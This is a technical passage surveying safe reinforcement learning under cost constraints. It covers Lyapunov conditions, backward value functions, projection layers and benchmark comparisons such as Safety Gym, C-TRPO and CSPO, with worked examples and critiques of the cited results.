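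$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \varepsilon(s_t)\big)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Let $n(s)$ be the expected number of visits that the baseline makes to state $s$ in an episode. To keep $L(s_0)$ within the limit, the allowances must fit into the baseline's slack. A linear program makes their sum as large as possible:

$$\max_{\varepsilon\ge0}\; \sum_s \varepsilon(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s n(s)\,\varepsilon(s) \le d - J_C(\pi_B).$$

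The solution puts the entire allowance on the least visited state, where each unit of allowance uses the least slack. If the allowance must be the same in every state, it equals the slack divided by the expected length of an episode.

Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline's cost is 3 and its episodes last ten steps. The constant allowance is then $(5-3)/10 = 0.2$ per step, and $L(s_0) = 3 + 10\times0.2 = 5$. If the baseline visits its least visited state once every ten episodes, the linear program would give that state an allowance of $2/0.1 = 20$ and every other state zero. If the baseline never visits some state, the program has no finite solution.

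With this $L$, the condition on a new policy becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[c(s,a)+L(s')\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_B}\big[c(s,a)+L(s')\big] + \varepsilon(s).$$

At each state, the new policy may do worse than the baseline by at most the allowance. In the example, suppose the robot has four steps and an expected cost of 1 left under the baseline, which gives $L = 1.8$. The baseline's next move costs nothing and leads to a state with $L = 1.6$. A shortcut also costs nothing at first, but it leads to a state with two steps and an expected cost of 2 left, where $L = 2.4$. If the baseline never takes the shortcut, the new policy may take it with probability up to 0.25, because $1.6 + 0.25\times0.8 = 1.8$.

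Chow and colleagues maximise the allowances to admit more policies, but a larger allowance can also exclude some, because it raises $L$ more where more time remains. With an allowance of 0.2 per step, a detour that adds three steps but no cost raises the next state's $L$ by 0.6, which breaks the condition. The condition would permit the detour if the allowance were zero.

In the example of the one-way door into the yard, the surrogate cost missed a large violation because the old data contained no visits to the yard. A condition at every state would apply in the yard too. With discounting, the proof still works if $\gamma L(s')$ replaces $L(s')$, and the constant allowance becomes $1-\gamma$ times the slack. With a slack of 5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition would limit the new policy to an average cost of 0.05 per step in the yard, where the dangerous policy incurred 1. But an algorithm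 can enforce this limit only if it knows what happens in the yard, from a model or from data.

### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration repeats three steps:

1. Compute the current policy's expected cost and build $L$ with that policy as the baseline.
2. Compute the current policy's expected reward for each action in each state.
3. At each state, choose the action probabilities with the highest expected reward among those that meet the Lyapunov condition.

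The third step solves a small linear program at each state, with one unknown per action. For a grid of 625 cells with four moves, this means 625 programs with four unknowns each, whereas the exact linear program for the whole CMDP has 2,500 unknowns.

If the first policy is feasible, every later one is too. The current policy meets its own condition, so the third step has a solution, and the proof above shows that whichever policy it selects is feasible. The reward return from each state also never falls. Since the current policy is among the candidates, the new action probabilities are at least as good at each state, and the standard policy-improvement argument extends this to the whole episode. With a small added term to break ties, the policies converge.

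Safe value iteration keeps an estimate of the reward for each action instead of evaluating each policy's reward in full. It updates this estimate by looking one step ahead under the best permitted action probabilities, then uses the resulting policy as the next baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that the policies stay feasible and that the algorithm converges, but they do not claim that the reward improves at every iteration.

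### When the result is optimal

Neither algorithm comes with a guarantee of reaching the best feasible policy. Chow and colleagues do prove that the best policy meets the Lyapunov condition when the baseline is close enough to it, for an allowance proportional to the distance between the two. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, one requirement is that at every state

$$D_{TV}(\pi^*, \pi_B) \le \frac{d - J_C(\pi_B)}{2T^2 c_{\max}},$$

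where $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy. In the example with a slack of 2, ten steps and a largest cost of 1, the distance can be at most 0.01. Nobody can check this in advance, since $\pi^*$ is unknown.

The requirement also restricts the theorem to problems in which the limit does not affect the best achievable reward or the baseline is already optimal. By the performance difference identity, changing the action probabilities by at most $\tau$ in total variation at every state raises the cost by at most $T^2 c_{\max}\tau$, which under the requirement is at most half of the baseline's slack. If the baseline has any slack, the best feasible policy must therefore have some left over. The limit then does not affect the best achievable reward, because if some infeasible policy earned more, mixing a little of it into the best feasible policy would raise the reward without breaking the limit.

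### How a baseline can shut out the best policy

Safe policy iteration can get stuck when reaching the best policy requires changing the actions at two states at once. In an invented task, a robot chooses between a long route with a reward of 5 and a narrow passage. Driving carefully through the passage earns 8 at no cost, and driving carelessly earns 9 at a cost of 10. If the average cost can be at most 1, the best policy always takes the passage and drives carelessly one time in ten, for an average reward of 8.1.

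Suppose the baseline always takes the long route, but would drive carelessly if it were in the passage. Episodes last two steps, so the constant allowance is 0.5. Entering the passage raises $L$ by 10, so the new policy may enter with probability at most 0.05. In the passage, the condition still permits careless driving, and the algorithm keeps it because careless driving earns more reward. A second baseline also takes the long route but would drive carefully in the passage, so entering doesn't raise $L$. The table compares the two.

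| Iteration | Careless baseline: chance of entering | Cost | Reward | Careful baseline: chance of entering | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 8.05 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 5.30 | 1 | 0.75 | 8.08 |
| Final | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.40 | 1 | 1.00 | 8.10 |

The two baselines behave identically in every episode, yet one leads to the best policy and the other to a reward of only 5.4. In both cases every policy is feasible and the reward rises at every iteration, so these guarantees do not prevent a poor result. Starting from the careless baseline, the algorithm would have to give up reward in the passage to make entering safe, but it never trades reward at one state for lower cost at another.

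### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the method in a 25 × 25 grid. The agent earned 1,000 for reaching a goal on the far side and lost 1 for each move. Each move had a 0.05 probability of going to a random neighbouring cell. In the standard setting, obstacles filled 30% of the grid, each visit to an obstacle had a cost of 1, and the limit on total cost was 5 over at most 200 steps. The results are averages over 20 trials.

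In their first experiments, Chow and colleagues gave the algorithms the environment's transition probabilities and started them from the policy with the lowest possible cost. They varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50%. Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration both stayed feasible throughout. Policy iteration earned good rewards at every density, but numerical problems reduced value iteration's reward as obstacles became denser. Lagrangian methods were near-optimal in most settings but broke the limit at higher densities.

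Simpler methods that also impose a condition at each state remained feasible but hardly improved on the starting policy. One of them divides the limit equally among all possible steps, which allows each step only a 2.5% chance of ending on an obstacle. The Lyapunov condition is less strict because the constraint cost it allows depends on the state and starts from what the baseline policy already incurs.

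On a larger 60 × 60 grid, both Lyapunov algorithms took about 25 seconds per iteration. Safe policy iteration needed 60 iterations, or about 1,500 seconds in total, and safe value iteration needed 200, or about 5,000 seconds. The exact linear program took more than 9,500 seconds but returns an optimal policy.

### Deep Q-learning versions

When the transition probabilities are unknown, neural networks have to estimate the quantities in the condition. Chow and colleagues train separate networks to predict the remaining reward, cost and number of steps. The cost and step predictions give the constant allowance, which is then used to estimate $L$ for each action. The algorithm solves for the best permitted action probabilities at a batch of sampled states, then trains a policy network to match them.

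The Lyapunov method has two versions, both of which learn from a replay buffer. SDQN extends deep Q-learning and estimates the reward of the best permitted actions, while SDPI follows policy iteration and estimates the reward of the current policy. For larger action sets, an entropy term gives the per-state problem a nearly closed-form solution. This solution resembles the target policy in FOCOPS, but it uses a separate multiplier computed at each state.

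The tests used the same kind of grid with limits of 1 and 5. The agent observed either its position or an image of the whole map. Training started from a randomised policy, which was not necessarily the feasible baseline that the guarantee requires. Once SDQN or SDPI had found a feasible policy, all its later policies were feasible, and its reward was sometimes similar to that of the unconstrained versions. The Lagrangian versions often earned less and broke the limit more often, even though Chow and colleagues chose the multipliers by an extensive grid search.

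These results are encouraging, but the proof does not cover the networks. An error in the estimated cost changes $L$, and the policy network may imitate a permitted policy imperfectly. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) identifies as an open problem whether the Lyapunov condition stays valid when networks approximate it and the agent meets states unlike its training data. Later versions for continuous actions face the same problem.

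### Backward value functions

The Lyapunov function bounds the cost still to come and leaves out what the agent has already spent. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, add an estimate of past cost. Their backward value function $B(s)$ is the average cost that the current policy has incurred by the time it reaches state $s$, including the cost at $s$ itself. The new policy must satisfy

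$$B(s) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - c(s) \le d$$

at every state, where $Q_C$ is the current policy's expected remaining cost after each action. Subtracting $c(s)$ avoids counting the present cost twice. With a limit of 5 and no cost at the present state, a robot that has spent 3 on average may spend 2 more.

A network can learn $B$ from ordinary episodes in the same way as a value function, except that the training target for $B(s_t)$, which is $c(s_t) + B(s_{t-1})$, uses the estimate at the previous state instead of the next one. Satija and colleagues list as an advantage that their condition doesn't require a linear program to compute an allowance, although Chow and colleagues' constant allowance doesn't require one either. Since $B$ is an average over all the ways of reaching a state, two robots at the same spot face the same condition even if one has accumulated a cost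 of 4 and the other a cost of 2.

The two conditions differ when bad luck leads to a state with a high remaining cost. Suppose a slip in one episode out of ten leaves the robot in a state where even the safest way out costs 6, and the robot otherwise incurs no cost. The overall cost is 0.6, which is within the limit of 5. The Lyapunov function can exceed 5 at that state, because only its starting value has to stay within the limit. The backward condition requires a total of at most 5 at every state, so no action satisfies it there.

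This example also shows a gap in the proof that the reward never falls. Satija and colleagues assume that the current policy meets its own condition, but the policy in this example does not, even though it is feasible. They acknowledge that the condition is stricter than the original limit, and that the final policy may therefore be suboptimal.

Their feasibility theorem requires each new policy to stay within a total variation distance of

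$$\frac{d - J_C(\pi_k)}{2T^2c_{\max}}$$

from the current policy at every state. The formula is the same as in Chow and colleagues' optimality condition, but an algorithm can enforce it, because both policies are known. However, the proof relies only on the size of the step and never on the backward value function. An update this small would keep the policy feasible even if it ignored cost altogether. With $T = 200$, a largest cost of 10 and a slack of 20, the distance can be at most 0.000025. An agent that mostly follows its preferred action exceeds this as soon as the preference changes at any state.

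Satija and colleagues compared the backward and Lyapunov methods on a 12 × 12 grid with a cost of 10 per pit and a limit of 20, using 20 random seeds. The backward method stayed closer to the limit but earned somewhat less reward. Both started from random policies, and the backward method exceeded the limit early in training.

On three simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each, the backward method stayed within the limit through most of training in every case except Point-Circle with PPO. There, some runs ended with a good feasible policy, while others got stuck over the limit despite the method's recovery steps.

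## Lyapunov constraints with neural networks

In a grid world, an algorithm can check the Lyapunov condition at every state. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so the condition becomes infinitely many constraints on one set of network weights. If the actions are also continuous, each constraint contains an integral over the actions. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) proposes two approximations. Parameter projection constrains the network's weights, using an average over sampled states. Action projection corrects each action just before the agent takes it.

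### What a condition at each state adds

With discounting and a constant allowance, the condition has a simple form. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, show that the Lyapunov function then differs from the baseline's expected remaining cost only by a constant, which cancels. With $z$ for the baseline's slack, this leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_B}(s,a)\big] \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,z \quad\text{at every state } s.$$

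By the performance difference identity, this keeps the new policy's extra cost at or below $z$, wherever the policy goes.

CPO imposes the same inequality only on average over the old policy's states. In the narrow-passage example, a limit of 1.8 gives an allowance of 0.009, and CPO would accept an unsafe policy whose expected cost advantage is 0.0045 on the open floor and 0.05 in the passage. The average, 0.0086, is within the allowance, but the value in the passage is more than five times the allowance. Enforcing the inequality at every state would let the robot enter with probability up to 0.2 and drive carelessly with probability up to 0.109. At those maximum probabilities, the true cost is exactly the limit of 1.80.

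### Parameter projection

Parameter projection first linearises the condition in the network's parameters. Applying the condition only at the worst state would be equivalent to applying it at every state, but a maximum over states has no gradient where the worst state changes. Chow and colleagues therefore average the linearised condition over sampled states, much as TRPO replaces the largest KL divergence with the average. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives $a^\top\Delta\theta \le z$, where $a$ is again the gradient of the surrogate cost.

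This is CPO's constraint, and the revised version of the paper, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, describes CPO without its line search as a special case of parameter projection. The averaging removes the protection of a condition at each state, so apart from linearisation error, parameter projection would accept the same unsafe policy in the passage.

The step itself differs from CPO's because a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ replaces the trust region:

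$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top\Delta\theta - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top\Delta\theta \le z.$$

Completing the square shows that the solution is the reward step $H^{-1}g/\beta$, followed by a KL projection onto the limit. This is PCPO's update with $1/\beta$ as the length factor.

Chow and colleagues also combine their constraints with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm that improves a policy by following the gradient of a learned $Q$ function with respect to the action. Unlike CPO, this method can reuse old data.

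### Action projection

Action projection keeps a condition at each state. It adds a final "safety layer" to the policy network, an idea that Dalal and colleagues had used in 2018 for limits on single steps. Let $x$ be the action the network proposes, $x_B$ the baseline's action in the same state, and $w$ the gradient of the baseline's $Q_C$ with respect to the action, taken at $x_B$. The layer finds the action nearest to $x$ that satisfies

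$$w^\top(x' - x_B) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = (1-\gamma)z.$$

With one cost, the solution is

$$x' = x - \max\left(0,\; \frac{w^\top(x-x_B)-\varepsilon}{w^\top w}\right)w.$$

The 2019 version prints a plus sign before the correction, which would push the action toward higher cost, and the revised version has a minus sign. With several costs, the layer needs a small quadratic-programming solver.

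For example, suppose a robot has a wall on its left, and its action consists of a speed and a left turn. The baseline drives straight at speed 0.5, so $x_B = (0.5, 0)$, and the network proposes $x = (1, 0)$. Let $w = (0.4, 0.3)$, so driving faster and turning left both raise the expected cost. With a slack of 5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the allowance is 0.05. The proposal would raise the predicted cost by 0.2, which is 0.15 more than allowed. The layer subtracts $0.6w$ from the proposal and returns $(0.76, -0.18)$, so the robot drives slower than the network proposed and steers slightly away from the wall.

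The revised version also lets the layer blend the proposal with the baseline's action before the correction. With equal weights, the result in the example is $(0.67, -0.06)$, which is closer to the baseline, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

The layer is differentiable, so an ordinary policy-gradient method can train the whole network. But Kushwaha and Biron warn that projection can bias gradients and slow convergence. For example, the formula shows that while the correction is active, changing the proposal along $w$ does not affect the final action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The network can then keep proposing the same unsafe speed because the reward signal does not penalize it.

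### The locomotion experiments

Chow and colleagues tested both projections with DDPG and PPO on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the first, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah incurred a cost of 1 for each step at a speed above 1. The other three were versions of the Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO experiments.

| Task | Steps per episode | Cost of 1 for | Limit with DDPG | Limit with PPO |
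|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 200 | each step above speed 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | 65 | each step outside the band | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | each bomb | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | up to 500 | each bomb | 10 | 5 |

In the learning curves, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method's cost fluctuated around the limit. In Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned much more reward but broke the limit more often. With PPO on the same task, it performed about as well as the Lyapunov methods. In the other tasks, it either earned less reward than one of the Lyapunov methods or broke the limit during training.

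Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. DDPG usually learned faster than PPO, but PPO controlled the cost better. Chow and colleagues suggest that the old data in DDPG's replay buffer, which comes from other policies, makes the cost harder to control tightly.

Several design choices weaken this evidence. The Gather tasks subtract 10 or 20 from the reward for each bomb, so even an unconstrained agent has a reason to avoid bombs. Ant-Gather starts with only eight bombs, so if each counts once, no policy can exceed the DDPG limit of 10. The comparison with CPO is also indirect, because Chow and colleagues replaced it with their own PPO version of parameter projection, which lacked CPO's line search.

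### The robot navigation test

In a second set of experiments, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away without a map. It received noisy distance readings in 64 directions and chose a forward speed and a turning speed five times a second, for at most 100 steps. The cost depended on the robot's speed during collisions, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. An attempt succeeded if the robot reached the goal before its total collision cost passed the limit of 100.

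Over 50 training runs, the Lyapunov methods had higher success rates than the Lagrangian and unconstrained methods. But every method ended with an average cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness in the task and possibly too strict a limit. (How strict it was is unclear. The printed cost divides the collision speed by 100, the number of steps, so an episode's total could never exceed the highest speed reached.)

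They then tested the trained policies in a larger building, 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. Success rates fell with distance for all methods but remained higher for the Lyapunov methods.

Finally, one action-projection policy ran on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kg and can reach 7 km/h. The robot travelled 500 metres through an office, completing 12 tasks five times each and avoiding people. When it found no clear path, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past an obstacle. It also wobbled, unlike in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation transferred to a real building, but no other method ran on the robot.

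### Where the guarantee is lost

Chow and colleagues state that their practical algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee". Each approximation removes part of the proof.

A network has to learn $Q_C$, and its small errors add up. If it underestimates the cost advantage by 0.05 at every state the new policy visits, the total cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ can be 5 higher than the condition allows. The critic also has the least data for states the policy seldom visits, where a condition at each state would be most useful.

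The safety layer adds a linearisation error. If the expected cost in the wall example also contained half the square of the change in speed, the corrected action would raise it by 0.084 instead of 0.05. Parameter projection has a similar error from linearising in the network's weights, and it also averages over sampled states.

Each new policy becomes the next baseline, and the proof requires a feasible baseline. If errors push one policy over its limit, $\varepsilon$ becomes negative and the condition requires expected cost to fall at every state, which may be impossible at some states. Where a reduction is possible, the layer's correction may still be too large. For example, if the policy exceeds its limit by 5, $\varepsilon$ is −0.05, and at a state where $w$ has length 0.01 the layer would move even the baseline's action by 5 units.

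Chow and colleagues therefore add a recovery rule similar to CPO's, and suggest aiming for a limit somewhat below the real one.

### An independent test

Sikchi and colleagues reimplemented action projection with DDPG, because the original code was unavailable, and tested it on 12 Safety Gym tasks. They trained each method for 20 million steps with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds. To see how much the recovery rule contributes, they included a BACKTRACK baseline, which alternates between reward steps and cost steps, as CRPO does.

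They also introduced Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization (LBPO), which replaces the projection with a log barrier on the condition at each state:

$$-\beta\log\Big(\varepsilon - \big[Q_C(s,\pi(s)) - Q_C(s,\pi_B(s))\big]\Big).$$

The table gives the share of policies that broke the limit during training, then the final reward as a share of unconstrained PPO's. The last row averages results over the eight tasks that use the two simpler robots, Point and Car.

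| Task | Action projection | CPO | BACKTRACK | PPO-Lagrangian | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.79 / 0.45 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.83 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| Point Push 1 | 0.12 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.38 | 0.19 / 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.68 |
| Car Goal 1 | 0.54 / 0.10 | 0.89 / 0.08 | 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.38 |
| Car Push 2 | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.43 |
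| Average of eight | 0.49 / 0.30 | 0.55 / 0.21 | 0.68 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.06 / 0.38 |

Action projection broke the limit about as often as PPO-Lagrangian, so it was far less stable than in the 2019 curves. A violation rate near one half can come from small random misses around the limit, so it does not imply large violations. On the four tasks with a four-legged robot, action projection, CPO and LBPO nearly always stayed within the limit but earned less than 2% of PPO's reward.

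Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery alone can explain the results of CPO and action projection. That conclusion is too strong for action projection, which had fewer unsafe policies than BACKTRACK in six of the eight Point and Car tasks, sometimes by a wide margin, although BACKTRACK earned more reward on average.

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (LBPO) gives two reasons for action projection's violations. The first is that each safety layer depends on the previous policy, which has its own safety layer, so an exact implementation would have to store every earlier policy. Training a plain network to imitate the corrected policy avoids this but introduces imitation errors. The second is that action projection is sensitive to errors in the critic $Q_C$. In a small test problem, violations rose quickly for action projection and CPO when the critic had fewer training samples, but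 not for LBPO.

We can learn little about conditions at each state from LBPO's success, however. The algorithm uses the barrier's gradient only at the current policy, where the bracket in the formula is zero. The gradient there is the cost gradient times $\beta/\varepsilon$, a factor that is the same at every state. LBPO is therefore a TRPO step with a multiplier inversely proportional to the slack, like IPO's. With $\beta = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is 0.1 at a slack of 5 and 1 at a slack of 0.5. The results are good evidence for keeping a margin, although Sikchi and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on these tasks.

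### Predicting violations

The Lyapunov proof requires a feasible first policy, which is often unavailable. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) addresses this by adding a predictor of violations to SDQN, the Lyapunov version of deep Q-learning. The predictor is a group of networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data. The average of their predictions estimates the probability that a sequence of actions will break the limit, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The agent picks the actions with the lowest weighted sum of probability and uncertainty. A transformer network lets the agent draw on a long history of observations.

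In grid worlds with limits of 1 and 5, SDQN became safe only towards the end of training, while the new method met the limits from the early episodes. The Lyapunov bound does not explain this difference, because the predictor chooses the actions during training and the Lyapunov condition affects only the policy that the agent is learning at the same time. The predictor must also learn from experience before it can give useful warnings. The printed weight on uncertainty, −2000, is puzzling because the agent minimises the sum, so a negative weight would favour uncertain actions.

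### Bounds on cost and proofs of stability

Many other methods that combine Lyapunov functions with neural networks aim to prove physical stability, which is a different property. Kushwaha and Biron define a Lyapunov function $V$ for stability as zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If $V$ falls at every step by an amount that depends on the distance from the target, the system converges to the target. The Lyapunov function in a CMDP is a budget for future cost. It has no target state, and it has to fall only on average, by at least the cost incurred.

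In a task where a cart balances a pole, there might be a cost of 1 for each step the cart spends near the end of its track. A CMDP Lyapunov function could show that the cart spends at most five steps there per episode on average. The pole might still fall over, because falling has no cost. A stability function could show that the cart and pole return to rest at the centre, but the cart might pass near the end of the track on the way.

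Neural networks also weaken stability proofs. One method in Kushwaha and Biron's review trains a network to act as $V$ by penalising it at sampled states where $V$ is negative or does not decrease. Without a model of the system, the algorithm must estimate the decrease from the difference between successive observations, which is sensitive to noise. Even if the network meets both conditions at every sampled state, the states in between remain unchecked.

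## How well the limits hold during training

With neural networks, none of these methods has a guarantee that is both useful and certain to apply, so researchers have to test how well the limits hold. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they measure.

### Measuring safety during training

The final cost is the average cost per episode at the end of training. It describes the policy to be deployed but leaves out what the agent did while learning. Cost regret adds up the amounts by which the policy exceeded the limit at every training iteration. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps.

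*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) provides three more measures. It divides training into epochs, each with one batch of data, and calls an epoch unsafe if its average cost exceeds the limit.

- Violation frequency is the share of unsafe epochs, counted after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
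- Reward preservation is the reward return after a recovery divided by the return before it.

The following invented example shows the average episode cost of two methods over ten iterations, with a limit of 25.

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20 | 22 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Method B | 20 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 24 |

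Both methods have a final cost of 24 and an average cost of 23.4 per episode over the run, which is a cost rate of 0.0234 with 1,000-step episodes. But method A has a cost regret of zero, while method B's is 50. Method B broke the limit in four of the ten iterations and took four iterations to recover. The cost rate does not reflect this because the very low costs in iterations 6 to 8 offset the earlier excess, but if the costs are collisions, driving carefully later does not undo them.

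The other measures have weaknesses too. Violation frequency counts a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 260. Time to safety can rank a method with many brief violations above one with a few longer ones. Reward preservation is misleading when returns are negative, because a fall from −1 to −2 gives a ratio of 2, which looks like an improvement. Cost regret depends on the number of iterations, so doubling the data per update roughly halves the regret for the same behaviour.

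All six start from average episode costs, which don't show how the cost is spread over an episode. A robot that spends 20 consecutive steps in a hazard has the same cost as one that enters a hazard 20 separate times for one step each. Eckel and colleagues propose measuring the expected longest run of unsafe steps, which is 20 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### Safety Gym and CPO's poor result

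Safety Gym, the 2019 suite from OpenAI, was an early attempt to give the field common tasks and measures. Its 18 benchmark tasks change the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe path. Ray and colleagues used it to compare CPO with TRPO, PPO and the Lagrangian versions of both.

CPO did worse at meeting the limits than the Lagrangian methods, the reverse of the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues called this surprising. The cause is probably persistent error in the surrogate cost, which a learned multiplier can correct but CPO cannot. Bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation, since Joshua Achiam was an author of both studies.

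### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Most recent comparisons use Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes it as having more varied tasks and better simulation than Safety Gym, but the same aim of testing whether an agent can learn a task without sacrificing safety during training.

Its navigation tasks resemble those of Safety Gym. A simulated robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, and incurs costs for entering hazards or touching the wrong objects. The locomotion tasks reward a robot for moving forward and add a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed limits as 3.21 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 2.62 for Ant.

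Coursey and colleagues point out that a poor policy is usually safe in the locomotion tasks, because a robot that hasn't yet learned to run can't run too fast. Training therefore tends to begin with a feasible policy, which particularly suits barrier methods.

Ji and colleagues also developed two algorithm libraries, OmniSafe and SafePO. Wagner and colleagues took the baselines for SB-TRPO from SafePO, and Belouadah and colleagues ran their whole comparison in OmniSafe. Both studies used small policy networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

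### The C-TRPO comparison

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on four navigation and four locomotion tasks. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. At the end of training, the average cost over all tasks was above the limit for CPO and CUP and below it for C-TRPO, which also had a competitive reward. The table gives the cost regret of five of the methods.

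| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | P3O | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 244 | 1,324 | 251 | 11 | 2,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 105 | 1,142 | 81 | 228 | 2,547 |
| Humanoid | 186 | 117 | 56 | 0 | 1,110 |
| Hopper | 1,056 | 3,568 | 1,423 | 14 | 6,076 |
| Car Button | 6,300 | 6,067 | 7,334 | 12,134 | 10,343 |
| Point Goal | 2,460 | 2,532 | 2,674 | 1,215 | 4,095 |
| Racecar Circle | 1,466 | 2,247 | 4,060 | 1,368 | 4,890 |
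| Point Push | 2,626 | 2,701 | 1,825 | 832 | 2,828 |

C-TRPO's advantage over CPO comes mainly from the locomotion tasks. In three of the four navigation tasks, the two methods had almost the same regret and C-TRPO finished over the limit, with costs of 36.8, 29.6 and 27.1. Its average final cost is good despite these violations because it stayed well under the limit in the locomotion tasks.

P3O had the lowest regret of all ten methods in six of the eight tasks. In the other two, HalfCheetah and Car Button, its regret was about twice C-TRPO's. Milosevic and colleagues note that P3O's low regret came with lower reward, because it finished far below the limit. It lost reward only in the navigation tasks, earning far less than C-TRPO in Racecar Circle and Point Goal but a similar amount with the running robots.

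PCPO was conservative in a different set of tasks. Its regret was low with Ant and HalfCheetah, but it earned only about half as much reward as C-TRPO with either robot.

The comparison between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian resembles the invented example. TRPO-Lagrangian did better at safe convergence, finishing at or under the limit in seven tasks, while CPO did so in only three. But CPO did better at safe exploration. Its cost regret was lower in all eight tasks because TRPO-Lagrangian oscillated more during training.

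### The CSPO comparison

Belouadah and colleagues tested twelve methods on four navigation and five locomotion tasks, again with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. Their own method, CSPO, is PPO-Lagrangian with an added correction for excess cost. The next table gives the number of tasks in which each of six methods finished above the limit, based on its cost over the last 100 of 500 epochs.

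| Method | Navigation tasks over 25 (of 4) | Locomotion tasks over 25 (of 5) | All tasks over 27.5 | Highest final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.5 |
| EPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25.2 |
| C-TRPO | 3 | 0 | 3 | 34.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 30.5 |
| CPPO-PID | 2 | 2 | 1 | 32.7 |
| IPO | 4 | 4 | 3 | 34.7 |

(CPPO-PID is the improved Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, applied to PPO.)

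IPO did worst, finishing over the limit in eight of nine tasks. However, many of the violations in the table are small. If a cost of up to 10% over the limit is acceptable, IPO fails in three tasks, the same number as C-TRPO, and PPO-Lagrangian fails in only one.

CSPO met the limit in every task and earned the most reward of the feasible methods in all four navigation tasks. Its weakest result was in HalfCheetah, where it earned a reward of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while C-TRPO earned 2,749 at almost the same cost.

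Methods that finished with a cost below the limit could still exceed it during training. Even CSPO's runs averaged between 13 and 123 unsafe epochs, depending on the task. With Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian had about the same number of unsafe epochs (123 and 122), but CSPO's correction ended violations sooner, after an average of 5 epochs rather than 14.

*CSPO* gives detailed recovery figures for six first-order methods. CSPO had the shortest time to safety in six of the nine tasks. APPO, a Lagrangian method with an added quadratic penalty, recovered faster in the other three. Reward preservation differed little between the methods and was within 10% of 1 in 48 of the 54 combinations of method and task.

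### Where the two comparisons agree

The two studies share six tasks. In both, C-TRPO met the limit with every locomotion robot and exceeded it in most of the navigation tasks. Car Button was difficult in both studies. Eight of the ten methods in the C-TRPO study finished over the limit on this task, and the two that met it earned zero or negative reward. CPO's final cost on the task was nearly identical in the two studies, at 33.5 and 33.3.

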